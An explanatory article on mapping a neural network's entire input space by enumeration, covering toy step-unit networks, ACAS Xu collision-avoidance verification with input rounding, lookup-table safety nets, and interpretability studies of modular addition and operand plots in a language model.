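# Mapping the full input space of a neural network

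## What does it mean to map a network's whole input space?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. One network might take the brightness of each pixel in an image and output a score for each digit the image could show. Another might take the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft and output a score for each turn a pilot could make. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates the output from the input. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is a function in the mathematical sense, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

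The *input space* of a network is the set of all inputs it can accept, whether or not they ever occur in use. For a network that takes small black-and-white images, it contains every possible pattern of black and white dots, almost all of which look like static. Developers normally judge a network on a test set, a sample of inputs that resemble the ones they expect in practice. Mapping the whole input space means finding out how many distinct outputs there are, which inputs produce the same output, which parts of the space training or testing missed, and which outputs never occur. The most direct method is *enumeration*, which means running the network on every input and recording every output. This requires the input space to be finite and small.

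### The basic terms

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a rule to the total. In a *ReLU unit*, short for rectified linear unit, the rule replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, write a layer of ReLU units as the map from x to max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the grid of weights and b the list of biases. A step unit outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

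A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a network computes at an inner layer for a given input. A classifier's final layer outputs one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label.

Language models follow the same pattern, with *tokens* (words or pieces of words) as their unit of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, presented GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their method starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer tokens, so any text can be written as tokens. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and its logits score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The model computes one hidden state per position in the text. *Recovering Input Text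 from Hidden States* (2026) explains that each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. The network is a fixed function, though a chatbot may answer the same question in different ways because software picks each token at random according to probabilities computed from the logits.

The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. A function is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same result, so no preimage holds more than one input. It is *surjective* if it produces every value in its output range, so no preimage is empty. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this textbook definition of surjectivity for whole networks and for individual layers. Two different inputs form a *collision* if they give exactly the same result at the point where the network is observed. A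 single ReLU unit produces many collisions because it outputs zero for every negative total.

A *verifier* is a program that takes a property and a region of the input space. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the region or returns an input that violates it. Froese and colleagues formulate the question as whether all inputs from one given set lead to outputs in another.

### A network with eight inputs

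A small network might have three inputs, each 0 or 1, that feed into two step units. All the weights are 1. The first unit has a bias of −1, so it fires (outputs 1) when at least one input is 1. The second has a bias of −2, so it fires when at least two inputs are 1. There are only eight possible inputs, so the whole input space fits in a table.

| Input | Number of 1s | First unit | Second unit | Output |
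|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1,0) |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1,0) |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1,0) |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1,1) |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1,1) |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1,1) |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1,1) |

Networks of this kind are used in research as well as in teaching. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses only binary inputs and step units, because such a network computes a Boolean function whatever its weights. One example is a unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a bias of −0.52. It fires if at least one of the first two inputs is 1 when the third is 0, but needs both to be 1 when the third is 1.

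In the table above, output (0,0) has one input, (1,0) has three and (1,1) has four. The two output units also allow (0,1), but it is an *unreachable output*: no input produces it, because an input with at least two 1s also has at least one. The function is therefore neither injective nor surjective. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that the preimages of a classifier's classes partition its input space, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one of them. Here the preimages have sizes 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8, a quick check that no input is missing from the map.

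A table also contains more information than a verifier's answer. For the property "the second unit fires whenever the first input is 1", a verifier would return 100 as an input that breaks it and stop. The table shows that 100 is the only failure among the four inputs that begin with 1, so the *violation rate*, the share of inputs in the region that break the property, is one in four.

The size of a preimage doesn't determine how its inputs are arranged in the input space. A *cluster* is a set of inputs with the same output that can be connected by small steps without changing the output along the way. Suppose a small step flips one bit. Flipping any bit of 100, 010 or 001 gives either 000 or an input with two 1s, which changes the output. So the preimage of (1,0) consists of three clusters of one input each. The preimage of (1,1) is a single cluster, since 111 is one flip away from each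 of the other three inputs. The input 000 forms its own cluster, so there are five clusters for three outputs. The count depends on the choice of step. If a step may flip two bits at once, the three clusters of (1,0) merge into one.

### Untested, untrained and unreachable

Suppose a tester runs the network on 000, 100, 110 and 111 and gets the outputs (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (1,1). These include every output the network can produce, but the tester has run only half the inputs. The other four, 010, 001, 101 and 011, make up the *untested region*, the part of the input space that contains no test inputs.

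This test reached 100 per cent of the outputs that occur, 75 per cent of those the format allows, 60 per cent of the clusters and 50 per cent of the inputs. Software testers must also choose among measures when they test real networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some measures that divide up the inputs and others that count output labels and confidence levels. As the small example shows, a test can score 100 per cent on an output measure and still miss many of the inputs.

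Training data can also miss part of the input space. Suppose the third input was always 0 during training. Ordinary training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the third input stayed at their starting value of 1. The inputs 001, 101, 011 and 111 then form an *untrained region*, a part of the input space for which the network had little or no training data. This region overlaps with the untested region but isn't identical to it. The tester ran 111, which was absent from training, and skipped 010, which training may well have included.

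Together, the two gaps can hide differences between networks. If the weights on the third input had started at 0, the input 001 would give (0,0), and 101 and 011 would give (1,0), but all four of the tester's results would be the same. This network and the original would disagree on three of the eight possible inputs, only because of starting weights that training never changed.

Training and testing can cover different parts of an input space. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language-model-style network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the other 70 per cent, so between training and testing they ran the network on every possible pair.

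An unreachable output is one that no input produces, so further tests will never produce (0,1). But the four test results alone don't show whether (0,1) is impossible or just hasn't come up yet. Showing that it is impossible takes either the full table or a proof. That finding would apply only to the current weights, and retraining could change it.

### Where one looks, and how finely

The number of distinct outputs a network has depends on where we read them and how precisely. If we change the three weights in both units of the example from 1, 1 and 1 to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and keep the biases, every row of the table above stays the same. The weighted sums inside the units, before the bias, are now 0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 3.3, a different value for each of the eight inputs. Rounded to whole numbers, those sums take four values. The two step units together give three distinct outputs,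 and the first unit alone gives two.

The same thing happens in a language model on an enormous scale. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also found no collisions in around 5 billion pairwise comparisons of 100,000 prompts. Counted by hidden state, there are as many distinct results as prompts. Counted by next token, if the software always picks the one with the highest logit, GPT-2 has at most 50,257 possible results. It has 50,257 to the power 1,024 full-length prompts, about 10^4814, so at least one token must be the continuation of 10^4809 prompts or more. Longer replies allow more distinct texts, so anyone giving a count needs to say whether it refers to hidden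 states, logits, labels or text.

Rounding also affects whether prompts collide. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) rounded the hidden states of several models more and more coarsely. The sampled prompts produced no collisions at 8 bits per number, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number only 2^12,288 different hidden states can exist, or about 10^3699. This is far fewer than the number of full-length prompts, so some of those prompts must collide, even if nobody ever finds a pair. At 32 bits, about 10^7398 hidden states are possible, which is more than the number of full-length prompts, so counting no longer proves that any must collide.

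When outputs vary almost continuously, a histogram is more useful than a count of distinct values. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) define a network's *output distribution* as the number of inputs, across the entire input space, that produce logits in each range of values. Their input space includes images that no human could recognise as anything, and they describe the usual test set as a very small and possibly biased part of it.

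### How large the input spaces are

Some input spaces are finite, such as the number pairs of Nanda and colleagues, and others can be made finite by rounding the inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) studies networks modelled on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five readings: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. These can vary continuously, so Jia and Rinard add a layer in front that rounds each reading to the nearest point of a fixed grid, a technique known as *input quantization*. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, the grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. A map of those points is complete for the network with the rounding layer, but it does not cover the original network's behaviour between grid points.

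| Input space | Source | Number of inputs | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 | Nanda and colleagues | 113² = 12,769 | 10^4 |
| Grid of aircraft positions and speeds | Jia and Rinard | 860,672 | 10^6 |
| Black-and-white images, 5 × 5 pixels | Liu and colleagues | 2^25 = 33,554,432 | 10^7.5 |
| Black-and-white images, 16 × 16 pixels | Shi and colleagues | 2^256 | 10^77 |
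| Grey-scale images, 28 × 28 pixels, 256 shades | Liu and colleagues | 256^784 | 10^1888 |
| Full-length GPT-2 prompts | Radford and colleagues | 50,257^1,024 | 10^4814 |

The last row leaves out shorter prompts, which together would add only about 0.002 per cent. The size of each space depends mainly on the length of the input. One more black-and-white pixel doubles the space, and one more token multiplies it by 50,257. Researchers have run every input in the first three spaces, but the other three are too large for any computer to run through.

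## When can every input simply be run?

The grid of 860,672 aircraft states comes from research on ACAS Xu, which warns a drone or its remote pilot when another aircraft, the intruder, gets too close. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Networks for this task have so few inputs that a computer can run every combination of rounded input values in under a second. For those runs to cover every input the network receives in flight, the aircraft has to round its sensor readings too.

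### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers divided the possible encounters into a grid of states and used dynamic programming, which works backwards in time from possible collisions, to compute a score for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system finds the current state in the table and issues the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the size of the full table as hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states where the scores varied smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers could have held a version under 120 MB, but not one that large, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

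Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table. The network had seven inputs: the five readings described earlier, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In many states the two best advisories have almost equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. The team therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network matched the table's turn advisories 72 to 74 per cent of the time with an ordinary penalty and 90 to 94 per cent with the new one.

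The network took up only 2.4 MB, but it needed 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues then replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Only one of them runs for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table without taking more storage. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0001451 with the final networks and 0.0001472 with the table. The researchers acknowledged that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The networks became a standard test for verifiers.

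### Running the whole grid

Jia and Rinard replaced the analysis of a network's interior with a list of its outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of values for each input. In their grid, the distances run from 0 to 56,000 feet, the angles are 9 degrees apart, and the speeds are 50, 100, 150 and 200 feet per second.
2. Add the rounding layer. If f is the original network and q the rounding, the new network computes f(q(x)).
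3. Run the network on all 860,672 combinations and record the outputs.
4. To check a property of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies R", find every grid state to which an input satisfying P can round, and check R there.

Because the training data for the original networks isn't public, Jia and Rinard generated their own table with a modified version of HorizontalCAS, an open-source system related to ACAS Xu, and trained two networks on it. The small one had five hidden layers of 50 units and the large one had seven layers of 100. Both covered the case where the previous advisory was "weak right" and the aircraft would lose vertical separation in five seconds. The test property requires the network to switch to "strong left" when an intruder is close by in a certain direction. Jia and Rinard compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that tracks ranges of values through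 the layers.

| Measurement | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, the same property, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 states, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| States with the same advisory as the lookup table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while running the whole grid took only a little over twice as long. Verification can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas enumeration takes the number of states multiplied by the time for one run. Enumeration also has to be done only once, because the finished list can be checked against any number of properties. The lookup table used seven time values and five previous advisories, so a full set would have 35 networks and about 30 million states. At these speeds,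 one core could run all the states in 13 to 30 seconds.

The fourth step is easy to get slightly wrong. Jia and Rinard checked the test property on the 60 grid states inside its limits, but some readings inside the limits round to grid states outside them. For example, one limit is that the angle to the intruder must be between −0.4 and −0.14 radians. A reading of −0.395 is within that range, but it rounds to the nearest grid value, −0.471, which is not. Including the states that such readings round to raises the number from 60 to 90. This adds practically no time, since a run of the whole grid already includes them.

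The agreement figures also show how much a safety property can leave out. The small network's advice differed from the table's in about 27,000 states, and the large network's differed in about 12,600. A complete list includes all of these states, while a proof of the test property covers only a few dozen.

### What the rounding layer changes

The proof applies to f(q(x)), the network with the rounding layer. It covers every possible reading, including those between grid points, because each reading rounds to a state that the researchers ran. If an aircraft used the network without the rounding layer, the proof would hold only for readings that fall exactly on the grid.

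The grid has no distances between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so rounding can change an intruder's recorded distance by up to 4,000 feet. Rounding can also change an angle by 4.5 degrees, which shifts the intruder's recorded position sideways by about 3,100 feet at a distance of 40,000 feet. At the boundary between two grid cells, a tiny change in a reading can change the advisory.

Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable because the original table also used the nearest grid point and performed well in simulation. But Julian and colleagues found that their network did better than the table in some encounters, which they attributed to its smoother behaviour between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near collision. Rounding the inputs gives up that advantage, though Jia and Rinard point out that a finer grid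 would recover some of it. Halving the spacing of all five inputs would multiply the number of states by about 32, to 27.5 million, which one core could run in 12 to 28 seconds. Each further halving would multiply the time by about 32.

Rounding doesn't always make a controller worse. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) reports that when random noise was added to the inputs, controllers trained with rounding did as well as full-precision ones or better at higher noise levels. The proposed explanation is that rounding removes some small disturbances while others push a reading into the next cell, so training favours controllers that behave steadily across neighbouring cells. This may not apply to Jia and Rinard's networks, because all their training points lay on the grid and so the rounding layer had no effect on training.

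### When a run counts as a proof

Many verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, warn that a property proved for this idealised network can fail on the real one, especially if the device stores its numbers in only 4 to 8 bits. This kind of quantization rounds the calculations inside the network, whereas Jia and Rinard's rounds only the inputs. Enumeration avoids the mismatch between the idealised and real networks because it runs the real program.

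The results may still depend on the machine. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and if two advisories have almost equal scores, that could change which one is chosen. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. The standard 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, exactly. Suppose the terms a unit adds are all whole-number multiples of the same power of two, and their absolute values total at most 2^24 times that power. Then, unless the power is extremely large or small, every partial sum is exact and the order makes no difference. If this holds for every unit, running each input once proves the result for any order of addition. The guarantee doesn't carry over to less precise formats, such as 16-bit arithmetic.

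Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the condition to small networks whose weights a language model had written from plain-language descriptions. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. They ran all 327,680 of its inputs in 4.5 seconds and found no errors. Another gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. After they corrected a single constant that had made every answer wrong by one day, they checked every date in 8 seconds and found no errors. For a network that routes internet-style addresses, testing about a million bit patterns covered all 2^32 possible addresses and took 23 seconds.

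Trained networks rarely meet this condition, because their weights are usually long binary fractions. For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate a limit on the total rounding error. If the winning score leads by more than this error could explain, the decision is the same in every order. Otherwise the safest course, which Jia and Rinard recommend, is to run the grid on the software that will be used in flight, or on an exact simulation of it.

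### Working backwards from collisions

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move after each one, so a correct advisory in one state doesn't guarantee a safe flight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) extended the rounding idea to whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory immediately, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line, so sensor noise and slow pilots can't explain any failure they found.

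They counted an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They then divided all such collisions into 1,267,200 starting partitions, one for each combination of 4 squares for the drone's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical movement.

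For each partition, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. It lists the rounded states that overlap this set and runs the networks on them. It keeps only the states in which a network outputs the advisory that leads to the collision, then goes back another second from those. If no states remain, the partition is unreachable. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

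Bak and Tran then replayed each such start in the original system, without rounding. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and searched again. A collision in the replay is a real failure of the original system, however coarse the grid, but a proof of safety holds only for the rounded system.

They had hoped to prove the system safe, but the search usually found real collisions in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is coming up behind it at 1,100 feet per second. When the two are about 54,500 feet apart, the drone is already clear of the intruder's path, but the network outputs "weak right". The turn eventually takes the drone back into the intruder's path. The two are 254 feet apart 54 seconds after the advisory, in a collision that would not have happened without it.

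Another failure involved a slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input's range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

They did prove the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid and checking 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes. The proof didn't extend to much lower speeds. At 964 feet per second, they found an encounter in which the original system let the aircraft come within 498.5 feet of each other, just inside the 500-foot limit.

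With both speeds fixed, the method proved safety in 60.6 seconds, using at most about two processor-hours. An earlier analysis of smaller HorizontalCAS networks at the same speeds took 227 processor-hours, although that method can also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

### The same failures by random simulation

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds these collisions. They ran 100 batches of encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the vertical gap closing. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number Julian and colleagues had used in an early evaluation, with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range.

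When the aircraft were at the same altitude, batches averaged 17.07 collisions, or one in about 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing an altitude gap, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million, so most batches had none. A random start in that case leads to a collision only if the aircraft also reach the same height just as they meet. Even 150 million simulations of each kind didn't produce the more extreme failures.

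| Speed in a collision (feet per second) | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone, same altitude | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest drone, vertical gap closing | 343.0 | 964.1 |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 | 390.1 |

Someone who had seen only the simulations might have concluded that drones flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe. But unlike a search for individual failures, the simulations provide an estimate of the violation rate, about 0.001 per cent of starts at the same altitude. Estimating the risk in real airspace would require realistic encounters instead of evenly spread ones. Bak and Tran add that even a good overall risk score, which compares collisions with and without the system, can hide collisions that the system causes.

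### Lookup tables and certification

Regulators have accepted ACAS X, but in the form of a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), explains that the system stores its scores in a numeric table and interpolates between grid points. The review mentions neural networks only to say that recent research has explored using them to compress the table. Developers test the system with simulations and flight tests.

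Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with a small lookup table. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid inputs each, and VCAS has nine networks with 4,053,465 each. The researchers ran every input and compared the network's advisory with the one in the original table. Where the network was wrong, they stored the correct advisory in the lookup table, which the system checks before it uses the network. The combination is correct at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. They also trained the networks on the whole grid, so no part of it is untrained, and memorising the data does no harm.

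| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid inputs, all networks | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Correct without the lookup table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For comparison, Christensen and colleagues say a system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory. Corrections make up 99.4 per cent of the VCAS total, and they estimate that a more compact file format would reduce it to about 20 MiB.

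They also compared the method with guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network may perform on unseen inputs. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, but here no grid input is unseen and the remaining error is zero. This is the researchers' reading of the guidance, which EASA is revising.

As with Jia and Rinard's method, the guarantee depends on rounding each reading in flight. An earlier safety net, from 2021, used verifiers to check whole boxes of the input space, so its guarantee also covered the points in between, but it worked only for fixed speeds and a single time value.

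HCAS and VCAS are also much smaller than the real systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each network. One core could run a network on all of them in 9 to 20 minutes at the speeds Jia and Rinard measured. Storing the corrections would be harder, because each network would need about 4.2 million of them even if it were still right 99.65 per cent of the time.

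## What does a complete table reveal about a network's inner workings?

The tables for the aircraft networks give an advisory for every state, but they don't show how the network computes it. The runs that produce the tables can also record the output of every unit on every input. Such records are useful in *mechanistic interpretability*, where researchers try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. A complete record is possible only for a tiny network, or for a narrow family of inputs to a large one.

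### Addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add modulo 113. It takes three tokens: the numbers a and b and an equals sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information about a and b to the equals sign's position. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and the final weights turn the layer's output into 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

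For any attention head or ReLU unit, the activity on all 12,769 input pairs forms a 113 × 113 grid. The grids Nanda and colleagues drew had regular ripples. One head's attention had a frequency of 35, meaning 35 full waves across the range of inputs, and one ReLU unit's activity had a frequency of 42. The researchers then used a Fourier transform, which splits a table into waves and gives the size of each. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had sizeable waves at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

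Waves are what one would expect from a network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle, and Nanda and colleagues proposed this method:

1. For each key frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder.
2. The attention heads and ReLU units combine the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
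3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these cosines for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. With frequency 14 alone, 37 would score 1 and 45 would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

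The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or 1,442,897 in all. A sum of the five cosines, each multiplied by one fitted coefficient, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in these logits. But a good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

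| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 ReLU units with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten combinations of ReLU activity that carry the key sines and cosines | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, or replacing the logits with the five fitted cosines, lowered the loss. The account isn't quite complete, because 79 of the 512 ReLU units didn't fit a single-frequency formula well.

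The inner tables also revealed a change during training that was not visible in the network's answers. The network first memorised its training pairs. Then, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, its loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the key frequencies, and again without them, and found that the network was gradually building the circular method during this time. Its test loss fell only later, as it shed what it had memorised.

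### The same answers by different methods

All networks that add perfectly modulo 113 have the same table of answers, however they work inside. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the circular method "Clock" and reports that networks with a similar structure often learn a different one, "Pizza". A small change in a network's width or attention strength can abruptly switch it from one method to the other. Many networks run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

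Whether these are two methods depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In these networks, each group of units responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, and the groups together identify the answer. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, for example, a unit that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it.

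A record of a network's inner activity can also fit more than one explanation of how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so the complete table has only four rows. The researchers listed every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of its units and connections, and ran each one as a separate network. They also searched through logical formulas for XOR and the ways to match them to the network's units. They found that more than one explanation can pass the standard tests.

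### Operand plots in a large language model

Nobody can list every input to a large language model, but researchers can fix most of the prompt and vary the rest. *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, published in 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, does this with addition problems given to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first train a substitute for some of the model's layers. It is made of *features*, units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name.

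An *operand plot* shows how active a feature is at the equals sign for each of the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. Each prompt has one cell in a 100 × 100 grid. For these prompts, the plot completely describes what the feature does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's companion paper, explains how to read the patterns. The cell counts below are for features that follow their rule exactly.

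| Pattern | What the feature responds to | Example | Active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical lines | One of the numbers | Second number ends in 9 | 1,000 |
| Diagonal lines | The sum | Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Separate points | A combination of the two numbers | First number ends in 6, second in 9 | 100 |
| Smeared patches | Approximate values | First number near 36, second near 60 | Varies |

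One feature that is active for 36 + 59 has the label "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. In its plot, the points for sums in this order form a lattice with a spacing of ten in both directions, with the first number at 6, 16, 26 and so on and the second at 9, 19, 29 and so on. The feature works more like a single entry in a table of one-digit additions than a detector of sums that end in 5. All the sums on the lattice end in 5, but so does 32 + 53, which isn't on it. The plot of a feature for "sum ends in 5" has 20 diagonal lines, for the sums 5, 15 and so on up to 195.

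The Anthropic researchers explain why the model needs the intermediate step to produce a clean diagonal line, where a feature is active only for pairs with a particular sum. A feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers adds a contribution from a to one from b and becomes active when the total is high enough. Together, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both of the first two pairs must therefore also be active for at least one of the other two, whose sums are 4 and 6.

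When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features gives an approximate sum, "near 92", and another gives the last digit, 5. Together they produce 95. The researchers tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if the last digits had been 6 and 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into such matches.

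The 10,000 prompts cover only one way of writing a sum, with numbers below 100, so the operand plot doesn't show how a feature is used in other text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found the "_6 + _9" feature at work in very different text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the feature changed the most likely prediction to 1997, and replacing it with a "_9 + _9" feature changed it to 1998.

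The plots also show features of the substitute, which only approximates the model. The largest substitute for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the outputs of the layers it replaced.

### Proofs that are shorter than the table

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much work an explanation can save. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four numbers was the longest input for which they could feasibly test every possibility. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

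Each network has one attention head and no ReLU layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to into the logits. In the hardest cases, such as 40, 40, 41, 40, the largest number still gets about 53 per cent of the attention. The copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

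Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy over all inputs. It consists of a program that computes this minimum from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proofs, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.07 billion |
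| Cubic: treat the network's parts separately | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic: also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. In the input 3, 17, 50, 20, the largest number, 50, and the last, 20, play special roles in the calculation. The proof checks simpler inputs that keep both but have at most one other number, such as 3, 3, 50, 20 and 17, 17, 50, 20. If the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original, because a mixture of 3s and 17s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Each simpler input has at most three distinct numbers, with 64 choices for each, so the work scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. If the network fails on any of the simpler inputs, the proof counts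 the original as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

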